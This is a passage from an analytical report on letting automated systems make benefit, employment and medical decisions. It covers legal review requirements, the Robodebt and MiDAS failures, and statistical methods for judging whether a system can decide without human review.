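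The second set is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he considered that bill overly broad and wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked. It would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law limits reliance on AI only in discipline and dismissal.

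Under California's SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that this reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result.

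The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that analyses timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to dismiss him.

The example works because the reviewer looks beyond the system's data. If she checked only the timecards, she would find that he was absent on those days and might consider the output corroborated. The law seems to allow either method, but checking only the system's data would miss errors caused by missing information. Employers may also argue that they didn't rely "primarily" on a system, since the law doesn't define "primarily".

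Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### What the laws require of reviewers

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of the reviewer | If the review falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | In force | Real influence on the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
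| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Breach of the Act, with possible fines |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | In force since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards |
| California, privacy regulations | Apply from January 2027 to existing uses | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other information, authority to change the decision | Notice, and usually a right to opt out or appeal |
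| California, SB 947 | Applies from July 2027 | Corroboration of the decision | The employer may not use the output |

The rules are most similar on causal power. In one form or another, they all call for a reviewer who can reject the system's output. They also call for her to know something about the case, although the privacy regulations and SB 947 are more specific about what she should consult. None of them covers in much detail whether she is tired or whether her manager rewards her for agreeing.

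None of them sets a minimum catch rate or expressly requires an organisation to measure one. SB 947 comes closest for individual cases, because it requires supporting evidence for each dismissal that rests mainly on a system. But an employer could comply without learning how often its reviewers corroborate a mistake. According to Mondaq, the ICO expects employers to check recruitment tools for bias regularly, including through monthly reviews. Those checks test the tool rather than the person reviewing its output.

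Neglect is only part of the reason for this. An organisation can prove from its records that a caseworker opened a file and had the authority to change the result, but measuring her catch rate requires cases with known errors. These laws also protect more than accuracy. The woman with the back injury has an interest in someone hearing her side and explaining the refusal, even if caseworkers make more mistakes on average than the system.

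An office that plans to later remove caseworkers from its decisions needs to know more than the law currently requires. Proof that caseworkers took part in each decision doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes they corrected.

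## Who answers for an automated decision, and how can that be shown beforehand?

When a caseworker refuses a claim, the claimant can ask her why, and the office can tell her to correct a mistake. Before a system refuses claims on its own, the office needs to settle who will explain a refusal, who can reverse it and who will pay for any harm. The supervised stages provide little evidence about how this will work, because the caseworker answered for the decisions throughout. But accountability depends mostly on arrangements such as contracts and appeal procedures, which the office can inspect and rehearse before launch.

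### Six parts of accountability

| Part | How the office could test it before launch | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker with legal authority | Ask a lawyer which law allows the decision, and which official answers for it | The answer is a committee or the software supplier |
| Records | Have an outsider reconstruct ten test decisions from the files | She has to ask the developers what happened |
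| Reasons | Show refusal letters to former claimants and ask what evidence would change the result | They can't say |
| An appeal that can reverse the outcome | File mock appeals, some with decisive new evidence | The refusal takes effect while the appeal waits |
| A party that pays for harm | Add up the cost of 300 identical mistakes and compare it with the insurance and the supplier's contract | The contract caps the supplier's share at a third of the cost |
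| Someone able and obliged to stop the system | Tell her to stop it, without warning, and time her | Letters still go out the next morning |

The tests matter more once software has replaced the caseworkers. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what managers lose when this happens. They lose some control, because software applies even vague or foolish instructions, where a caseworker can use her common sense. They also find it harder to monitor how decisions are made. An auditor can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim, but may learn nothing from a system that keeps no record of its reasons.

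A rehearsal can show that an official knows how to stop the system, but not that she would stop it when her minister is counting on the savings.

### Robodebt in Australia

Two government systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, show what can happen when parts of accountability are missing. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic and MiDAS followed fixed rules that people had written, so neither was modern machine learning.

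Robodebt began in 2015, when Australia's Department of Human Services set out to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The department took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department could demand money back.

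Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, points out that the method assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption was unlikely to hold for people without regular full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year straddles two tax years.

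The woman would then have to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. A critic told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that the scheme effectively shifted the burden of proof from the benefits agency to the people it accused.

Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, APRA. But the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and it ended in 2020, according to *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia. The statement puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and accuses ministers of ignoring repeated warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts. The ministers'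 political opponents issued it after taking office.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, also examined the scheme. The summary of its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concludes that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the final report's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the government had illegally collected more than a billion Australian dollars.

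The most basic thing missing was legal authority. Commissioner Catherine Holmes writes in a preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that there seems to have been little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that its introduction was rushed. According to the Goulburn Post, former prime minister Scott Morrison testified that he had been told averaging was established practice, and the Commission rejected this testimony as untrue. A legal opinion signed before the launch would have left much less to dispute eight years later.

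Robodebt also lacked adequate records and reasons. An annual income total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so there was no real evidence of an overpayment when a debt was based only on an average. Ministers could have stopped the scheme in 2016, but nothing obliged them to act until the matter reached a court. The Commission recommended referring several people for criminal prosecution or civil action. Those referrals may deter others, but they came years too late for people who had already paid.

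### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It cost $47 million, and a state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records. According to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a worker's pay over every week of a quarter, even if she had truthfully reported no income in some weeks. If the figures did not match, MiDAS flagged the claim and sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire to answer within ten days.

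Certain answers, or no answer at all, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). The worker then had 30 days to protest. After that, the agency could take her tax refunds or part of her wages.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts events as Grant Bauserman alleged them. He received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It declared the finding void only in September, after reviewing what he had submitted, and later returned his money.

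Bauserman appealed correctly and won, but the agency had already taken his money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the chance to protest because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. It published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

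| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This means the agency withdrew about 34,000 fully automated findings and about 10,000 in which staff had taken part. These figures come from the agency's own review. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so withdrawing a finding did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing.

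Other error rates reported for MiDAS are higher because they cover different cases. A Guardian report in the AI Incident Database gives a rate of 93 per cent for the first 22,427 computer-only findings that the agency reviewed. The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), though people with good cases were probably more likely to appeal.

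The error rate was about half as high when investigators were involved, but they may not be the reason. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so their cases may have been stronger to begin with. Even with an investigator involved, nearly half the findings were not upheld.

By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that staff had originally worked on and reversed 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of these reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Investigators couldn't correct this mistake if they were applying the same rule as the software. Another 15 per cent of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, came after the agency reached claimants and learned something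 new. Phoning claimants before accusing them might have prevented many of these errors.

### Who could have stopped MiDAS

Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS had several formal elements of accountability. The director's name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. She received regular updates on the project and could approve changes to the system.

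In August 2015, after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, the director switched off the automatic findings, which had been running for 22 months. A lawyer who led the agency's policy unit testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear whether he advised her, her predecessor or both.

The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collecting. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and phone customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its free phone lines. A mock appeal before launch could have exposed this problem in an afternoon.

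The agency's legal authority was also in doubt. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the director that an automated system may not make findings of fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation that November, two years after the launch. The agency could have asked for the department's view before launching the system.

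Compensation took the longest. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). An earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). Separately, the agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people after reversing the findings against them.

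### What changed afterwards

Michigan's later safeguards address several of these failures, and none required better software than the state had in 2013. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed in a 2017 settlement of another lawsuit to keep making reasonable attempts to contact claimants and to send fraud findings by post as well as email. It would also continue to obtain wage records showing which week someone had worked, and to delay collection during an appeal.

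In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, part of the current federal guidance on AI, advises agencies to make sure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible for any government decision involving AI. During design, agencies should consider whether the system fits the law that gives decision-makers their powers, whether decision-makers will still weigh everything the law requires, and whether they can override the output. Once the system is running, agencies should consider what decision-makers need to know about it and what records to keep of their reasoning. If agencies later extend its use, they should consider how to assess and test the changes.

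The question about legal powers is the one officials most needed to ask about Robodebt, and the advice on later changes is useful for any programme that grows in stages. But the guidance only sets out what agencies "should consider", so an agency could consider the legal question, get a worrying answer and carry on. The accountability section also doesn't require anyone to stop a harmful system, and it doesn't settle who pays for the harm.

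### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can name the wrong person as responsible for an automated decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

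One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Early news coverage blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks, and designers had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information.

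Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a recoverable stall. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to formal rules. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. For certification purposes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only a human error is recorded.

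A deferral rule could have the same effect in the benefit office. Suppose the system passes a difficult claim to a caseworker at 4.50 pm, along with 60 others due that day. She misses the consultant's letter and refuses the claim. The log shows that the system deferred correctly and the caseworker made a mistake.

The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely when an accident attracts immediate publicity and when the operator could see at least some sign of trouble.

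Her argument is based on a few accidents. It concerns how people assign blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. She also suggests that people who blame themselves may not use their legal rights.

### A physician's name on the software's prescription

In Utah's renewal pilots, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, including those the physician has not reviewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a physician approves each prescription "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set" for the system.

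These two kinds of approval involve different amounts of control. A physician who writes the protocol decides, for example, which side effects should stop a renewal, and can reasonably answer for that choice. But she doesn't control whether the software follows the protocol for a particular patient, so blaming her when it renews a drug despite a side effect she listed would make her a crumple zone.

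The risk may be greatest while physicians are still reviewing each renewal. If the man on amlodipine comes to harm because his hospital doctor had stopped the drug, the records will show that a qualified person reviewed his case and approved the renewal, although nothing in the file could have warned her. A physician who never saw the renewal is more like the Therac-25 technician, and people may more easily see that the fault lay elsewhere.

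Before launch, a company could give its physicians a few test files with the decisive fact missing. If none of them could have found that fact with the time and records available, the company should not expect them to answer for mistakes caused by that kind of omission.

### Who should pay when the system is wrong

Holding the professional liable is the most familiar arrangement. A patient knows whose name is on the prescription, and physicians already have licences and insurance. Liability also gives a physician a strong reason to check the outputs she sees. But it can't make her catch mistakes in outputs she never sees, and she usually can't repair the software.

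The deploying organisation has more control. It chooses the system, sets the caseload, runs the appeals and can switch the system off. It is also easier for an injured person to identify than a particular programmer or manager. In Michigan, the state Supreme Court eventually ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state, holding that it could be liable for its agents' violations of constitutional rights. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, which allowed damages in some cases, but thought these claims failed it.

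Suing individual officials was harder. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two MiDAS supervisors were immune, because it was not clearly established in law that the procedures used for the four remaining claimants were inadequate. The state therefore made the payment, rather than the officials who had run the system. When a public body compensates people this way, its officials may have little personal reason to act sooner.

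The developer is often best placed to fix a fault, and can fix it for every customer at once. But it may respond that the customer wrote the rules. For example, agency staff drafted many of the forms that MiDAS sent, and two contractors who worked on the system argued that they had not caused the claimants' injuries. In 2021 a judge found enough evidence for the case against them to continue, and it was still pending two years later. Injured claimants should not have to wait for this kind of dispute to end.

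A contract can settle in advance who pays for a faulty automated decision. Suppose a fault produces 300 wrongful refusals that cost claimants $5,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. The benefit office could pay the claimants first and then recover the money from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at $500,000, the office has to pay the other $1 million, and the developer has less reason to prevent the fault. Insurance could cover the gap. Utah requires its pilot companies to carry it unless they insure themselves. The office should check that the policy would pay for 300 identical mistakes, because one software fault can affect every similar claim at once, whereas caseworkers' mistakes tend to be more scattered.

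An injured person would probably find it simplest to claim from the organisation, which can then divide the bill with the developer. Professionals would answer for the cases they actually judged, so their liability has to change with their role. If a physician reviews every renewal at first and only one in ten later, a contract that keeps her liable for all of them makes her answer for the nine in ten she never saw.

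## What evidence would justify letting a system decide alone?

An office can inspect its accountability arrangements before launch, but it has to measure whether the system decides well enough. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which reviewer and system reach the same result. Collecting it takes almost no extra effort because reviewers produce it as they work, but it is weak evidence for removing them. An office learns much more if caseworkers decide without seeing the system's answers, independent experts judge both sets of decisions, and a trial then compares the system with the present process.

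### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

Suppose the benefit office's system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. The caseworkers see each recommendation, fix 40 of the errors and never reject a correct recommendation. They agree with the system on the other 960 claims, so the office records 96 per cent agreement for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time.

If reviewers raise no false alarms, the agreement rate is 1 − *pc*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *c* is the catch rate. A rate of 96 per cent could mean that the system is wrong 4 per cent of the time and the caseworkers catch every error, or that it is wrong 40 per cent of the time and they catch one error in ten. Worse, careless checking raises the agreement rate. If the caseworkers in the example caught only 10 of the 100 errors, it would rise to 99 per cent.

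Doctronic, the company in Utah's first renewal pilot, had published a figure of this kind before the pilot began. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's system with clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent-care patients. The system questioned each patient by text chat and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. The clinician received a copy of the note and then saw the patient by video. GPT-4, a language model, judged the two treatment plans compatible in 496 cases, or 99.2 per cent. The main diagnoses matched in 81 per cent.

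In all four example pairs of notes in the paper, the clinician's history refers the reader to the "intake", apparently the system's own note. In one pair, the clinician's follow-up was to go over the intake's plan with the patient, and GPT-4 counted the two plans as aligned. Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that seeing the system's notes first may have influenced the clinicians, and that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy".

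The patients in the study had complaints such as sinusitis and flu, and nobody had tested whether Doctronic's system could tell when a long-term drug should be stopped. Others still took the 99.2 per cent figure as evidence of safety. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and that it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. *AI aided prescription renewal pilot project covers safety bases* (2026), from the American advocacy group Independent Women, calls the figure "a stellar safety record".

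### When almost every answer is yes

If doctors approve 950 of 1,000 requests, a system that approves everything agrees with them 95 per cent of the time without reading a single file. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, given how often each side says yes:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Here are three systems that handle the same 1,000 requests, of which the doctors refuse 50:

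| System | Doctors' refusals it also refuses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 50 | 95% | 0 |
| Refuses 50 requests | 30 of 50 | 96% | 0.58 |
| Refuses 140 requests | 50 of 50 | 91% | 0.49 |

Kappa makes it clear that the system that approves everything is poor, although its agreement rate is almost the same as that of the system in the next row. But the cautious system in the last row still has a lower kappa than the one that approves 20 requests the doctors would refuse. The cautious system is probably the safest if a wrong approval can put someone in hospital and a wrong refusal means a phone call to a doctor. An office should therefore also report the share of the experts' refusals that the system reproduces. Neither that share nor kappa is useful if the experts saw the system's answer first.

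### What a clean record can rule out

A programme may reach its first gate with no serious errors and still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence after *n* cases without a serious error. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three.

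| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 100,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The third row comes from *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study that planned for 1,250 patients and used the rule to work out what an absence of liver problems would show. Physicians must also review renewals for 1,250 patients in the first two phases of Doctronic's agreement. The researchers expected a few liver problems whatever drug people took, so they added comparison groups. A renewal programme also needs a comparison group, because some patients come to harm whoever renews their tablets.

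A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody looked carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who meet a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. A company that waits for complaints, for example, will not hear from a man who collapses and never connects the collapse with his prescription renewal.

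Under this rule, even a modest gate can require a lot of evidence. The benefit office's gate was fewer than one wrong refusal in 500. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting it, the office would need to have about 1,500 refusals independently checked and find no mistakes. If it found one, it would need about 2,400 checked refusals in total.

Agreement rates from small samples are uncertain too. After 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 89 to 98 per cent. If a gate requires 95 per cent agreement over 100 cases, as Nolla's first gate roughly does, a system whose true rate is 92 per cent will pass about 18 per cent of the time.

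### Running the system where nobody can see it

In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide them. Medical researchers usually call this a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials on images of tissue samples, adds that the system should not change during the trial.

The benefit office could run its system this way for three months. The caseworkers would decide every claim as before, so no claimant would be at risk, and their decisions would be independent of the system's. This kind of trial suits automation better than decision support, because an office considering automation wants to know what the system would do by itself.

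A silent trial can uncover problems that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that used kidney images to predict which infants had a blockage. In development, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one. In the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

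Such trials are still uncommon, and their quality varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent evaluations. Most reported technical scores such as AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running these trials, which Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

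Shadow mode can't test anything that depends on people seeing or receiving the output. Korom and colleagues report that slow computers were delaying the tool's feedback at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Testing before deployment had missed the problem, and it was found only by watching clinicians at work. Shadow mode also wouldn't show the benefit office how claimants behave once they know that software reads their forms.

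### Experts who don't know whose answer it is

Suppose the system and the caseworkers agree on 900 of 1,000 claims during the silent period. A panel of experienced officials then reads the original files for the other 100, with both answers in the same format and no labels showing which is the system's. The panel sides with the system on 60 and the caseworker on 40.

The panel also needs to check some of the claims on which the system and the caseworkers agreed. If it draws 100 of those 900 at random and finds that both were wrong on three, they share about 27 mistakes in all. That brings the system's total to about 67 mistakes and the caseworkers' to about 87. The panel can tell which did better from the disputed claims alone, because a shared mistake counts equally against both. But the office also has to decide whether 67 mistakes are tolerable, and with a sample of only 100, the number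 of shared mistakes could be anything from about 6 to 77.

Hiding the source of an answer can be difficult. In the Doctronic study, a physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes in which the main diagnoses appeared to differ. Hayat and colleagues gave up on blinding the physician because the system's notes were so uniform that anyone could recognise them after a few pairs. The physician preferred the system's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in 9, and knowing which was which may have influenced those choices. An office could reduce the problem by showing the panel only the decision and the main facts behind it.

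Using another AI model as the judge is cheaper, but someone has to check its judgments. In 36 of the 97 pairs, the physician found that the two diagnoses were the same and GPT-4 had missed the match. The paper gives no equivalent figure for how often GPT-4 reported a match where there was none, the error that would have inflated the 99.2 per cent.

### Outcomes that exist for only some of the cases

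Panels can be wrong, but outcomes are not always available as a check, because a decision often determines whether anyone learns how the case turned out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. In medicine, a version of it is called verification bias. Doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test, so a model's measured accuracy depends on whom they tested (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

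D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. If the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed who was right. If the AI would have granted a loan that the officer had refused, there was no loan and no record. With invented numbers, 1,000 applications might divide like this:

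| Loan officer | AI | Applications | What the lender knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Grants | 650 | Who repaid |
| Grants | Refuses | 50 | 20 defaulted, 30 repaid |
| Refuses | Grants | 150 | Nothing |
| Refuses | Refuses | 150 | Nothing |

The AI and the officers are either both right or both wrong when they agree, so only the middle two rows matter for comparing them. On the 50 loans that the officers granted and the AI would have refused, the officers made 20 mistakes and the AI would have made 30. On the 150 that only the AI would have granted, it would have made 150 fewer mistakes than the officers if every applicant had repaid, and 150 more if every applicant had defaulted. Overall, the AI would have made between 140 fewer and 160 more mistakes than the officers, so a lender can't use this comparison to decide whether to automate.

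D’Amour gives the width of this range, for a single group of human decision-makers, as

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer refuses, AI grants),

where a bad loan costs 1 and a wrongful refusal costs ℓ. Each applicant with an unknown outcome either counts 1 against the AI or counts ℓ in its favour. With equal costs and 15 per cent of applications in that row, the width is 0.3, or 300 mistakes per 1,000 applications.

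The lender could guess how the 150 would have behaved from similar applicants who did get loans. But an officer may have refused someone because his shop looked empty, which the application form doesn't record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what only the human saw leads to misleading evaluations. The more recent *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can still give an exact answer only by assuming, among other things, that the recorded data account for why some outcomes are missing.

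Lakkaraju and her co-authors get round part of the problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 90 of 100 applicants and a strict one approves 70 of 100 similar applicants. The researcher takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the algorithm rates riskiest. If 5 of the remaining 70 borrowers defaulted, against 8 of the strict officer's 70, the algorithm chose better at the same approval rate. Contraction cannot evaluate an algorithm that would approve applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

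A randomised trial of the AI's advice, like the Wisconsin bail trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, can narrow the range further while people still make every decision. It measures how the advice changes human accuracy without guessing at unseen outcomes. D’Amour explains that it still gives only a range for how well the algorithm would do alone, but a narrower one, because the decisions made with and without the advice reveal somewhat different outcomes.

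A lender could find out more directly by granting 30 of the 150 disputed loans, chosen at random, and seeing who repays. A court could hardly release defendants at random for an evaluation, and a benefit office would do better to thoroughly investigate a random sample of its refusals.

### A trial in which the system really decides

If the system does well in a silent trial, the office could assign claims at random to the system or to the caseworkers and have a blinded panel check the decisions. This would compare the two under the same conditions, including those that shadow mode leaves out. If the office would accept a system that is no worse than its caseworkers, perhaps because it is faster, it should run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers have used this design to test AI in breast screening.

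If caseworkers are wrong on 5 per cent of claims and the margin is one percentage point, the office needs about 7,500 claims in each group to give an equally accurate system an 80 per cent chance of passing. Suppose the trial finds error rates of 5.2 per cent for the system and 5.0 per cent for the caseworkers. The system's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 points lower than the caseworkers' to 0.9 points higher. The system passes because 0.9 is inside the margin.

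With only 200 claims in each group, the same two results would be compatible with the system having a true error rate more than four percentage points higher than the caseworkers'. The office could correctly report "no significant difference", but it would have little reason to automate.

Widening the margin to two points would cut the trial to about 1,900 claims per group, which gives an office in a hurry an incentive to do so. Each point allows up to 1,000 extra wrong decisions per 100,000 claims. It is a political question how many extra errors the public should accept, and the office should answer it in writing before anyone sees the results.

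The trial also exposes real claimants to an unproven system, so it should come late in the sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes such a sequence for software that chooses heart drugs. Developers would test the model on old data and then on data from other places and periods. They would then run a silent trial of a locked version, a small study of how clinicians use it, and a randomised trial, followed by continued monitoring. However, the randomised trial would compare AI-assisted prescribing with ordinary prescribing. To justify removing the prescriber, the developers would need a further trial in which the system prescribed alone.

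### As good as whom?

PHTI's workshop participants felt strongly that a system should be compared with the care patients now get in the same area, because only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. For many people who might use a mental health chatbot, for example, the alternative is no care. The participants disagreed about how much evidence to require. They expected well-funded hospitals to ask for non-inferiority data and local testing, and thought poorer ones might accept less where the alternatives are clearly worse.

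Delay can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Suppose caseworkers take ten weeks per claim and get 50 in 1,000 wrong, while the system decides the same day and gets 60 wrong. For every 1,000 claims, the system saves claimants a total of 10,000 weeks of waiting but makes ten more wrong decisions. Even if all ten were refusals that took 30 weeks to reverse on appeal, they would add 300 weeks of waiting.

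That calculation favours the system, but it assumes that everyone wrongly refused will appeal, and most may not. It also makes a poor system easier to justify the longer an office lets its queue grow. The office should compare the system not only with the present queue but also with the extra caseworkers it could hire for the same money.

Matching the average professional is a reasonable minimum when people already get prompt decisions. However, a court that automated on that basis would lose the overrides of the one judge in ten who beat the algorithm in Angelova and her co-authors' study. Requiring a system to match the best professionals could leave patients without care while they wait for a standard that few doctors meet. PHTI's participants saw the same problem with self-driving cars, which people expect to be nearly perfect rather than just better than human drivers.

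The participants also wanted benchmarks based on clinical outcomes, such as how long a patient takes to reach a healthy blood pressure. But one proposed measuring agreement with physicians, by asking whether the output is "consistent with what we would expect a physician to do".

### Serious errors and small groups

Two systems can each be wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims and do very different amounts of harm. One might underpay 20 people by a few dollars, while the other underpays 17 and refuses three people who have no other income. Before testing begins, an office should set a separate limit on errors at each level of severity. Checking the strictest limit will require the most test cases, because the worst errors are usually the rarest.

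An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If a system is wrong on 2 per cent of 900 ordinary claims and 12 per cent of 100 claims from people whose conditions come and go, like the woman with the back injury, its overall error rate is 3 per cent.

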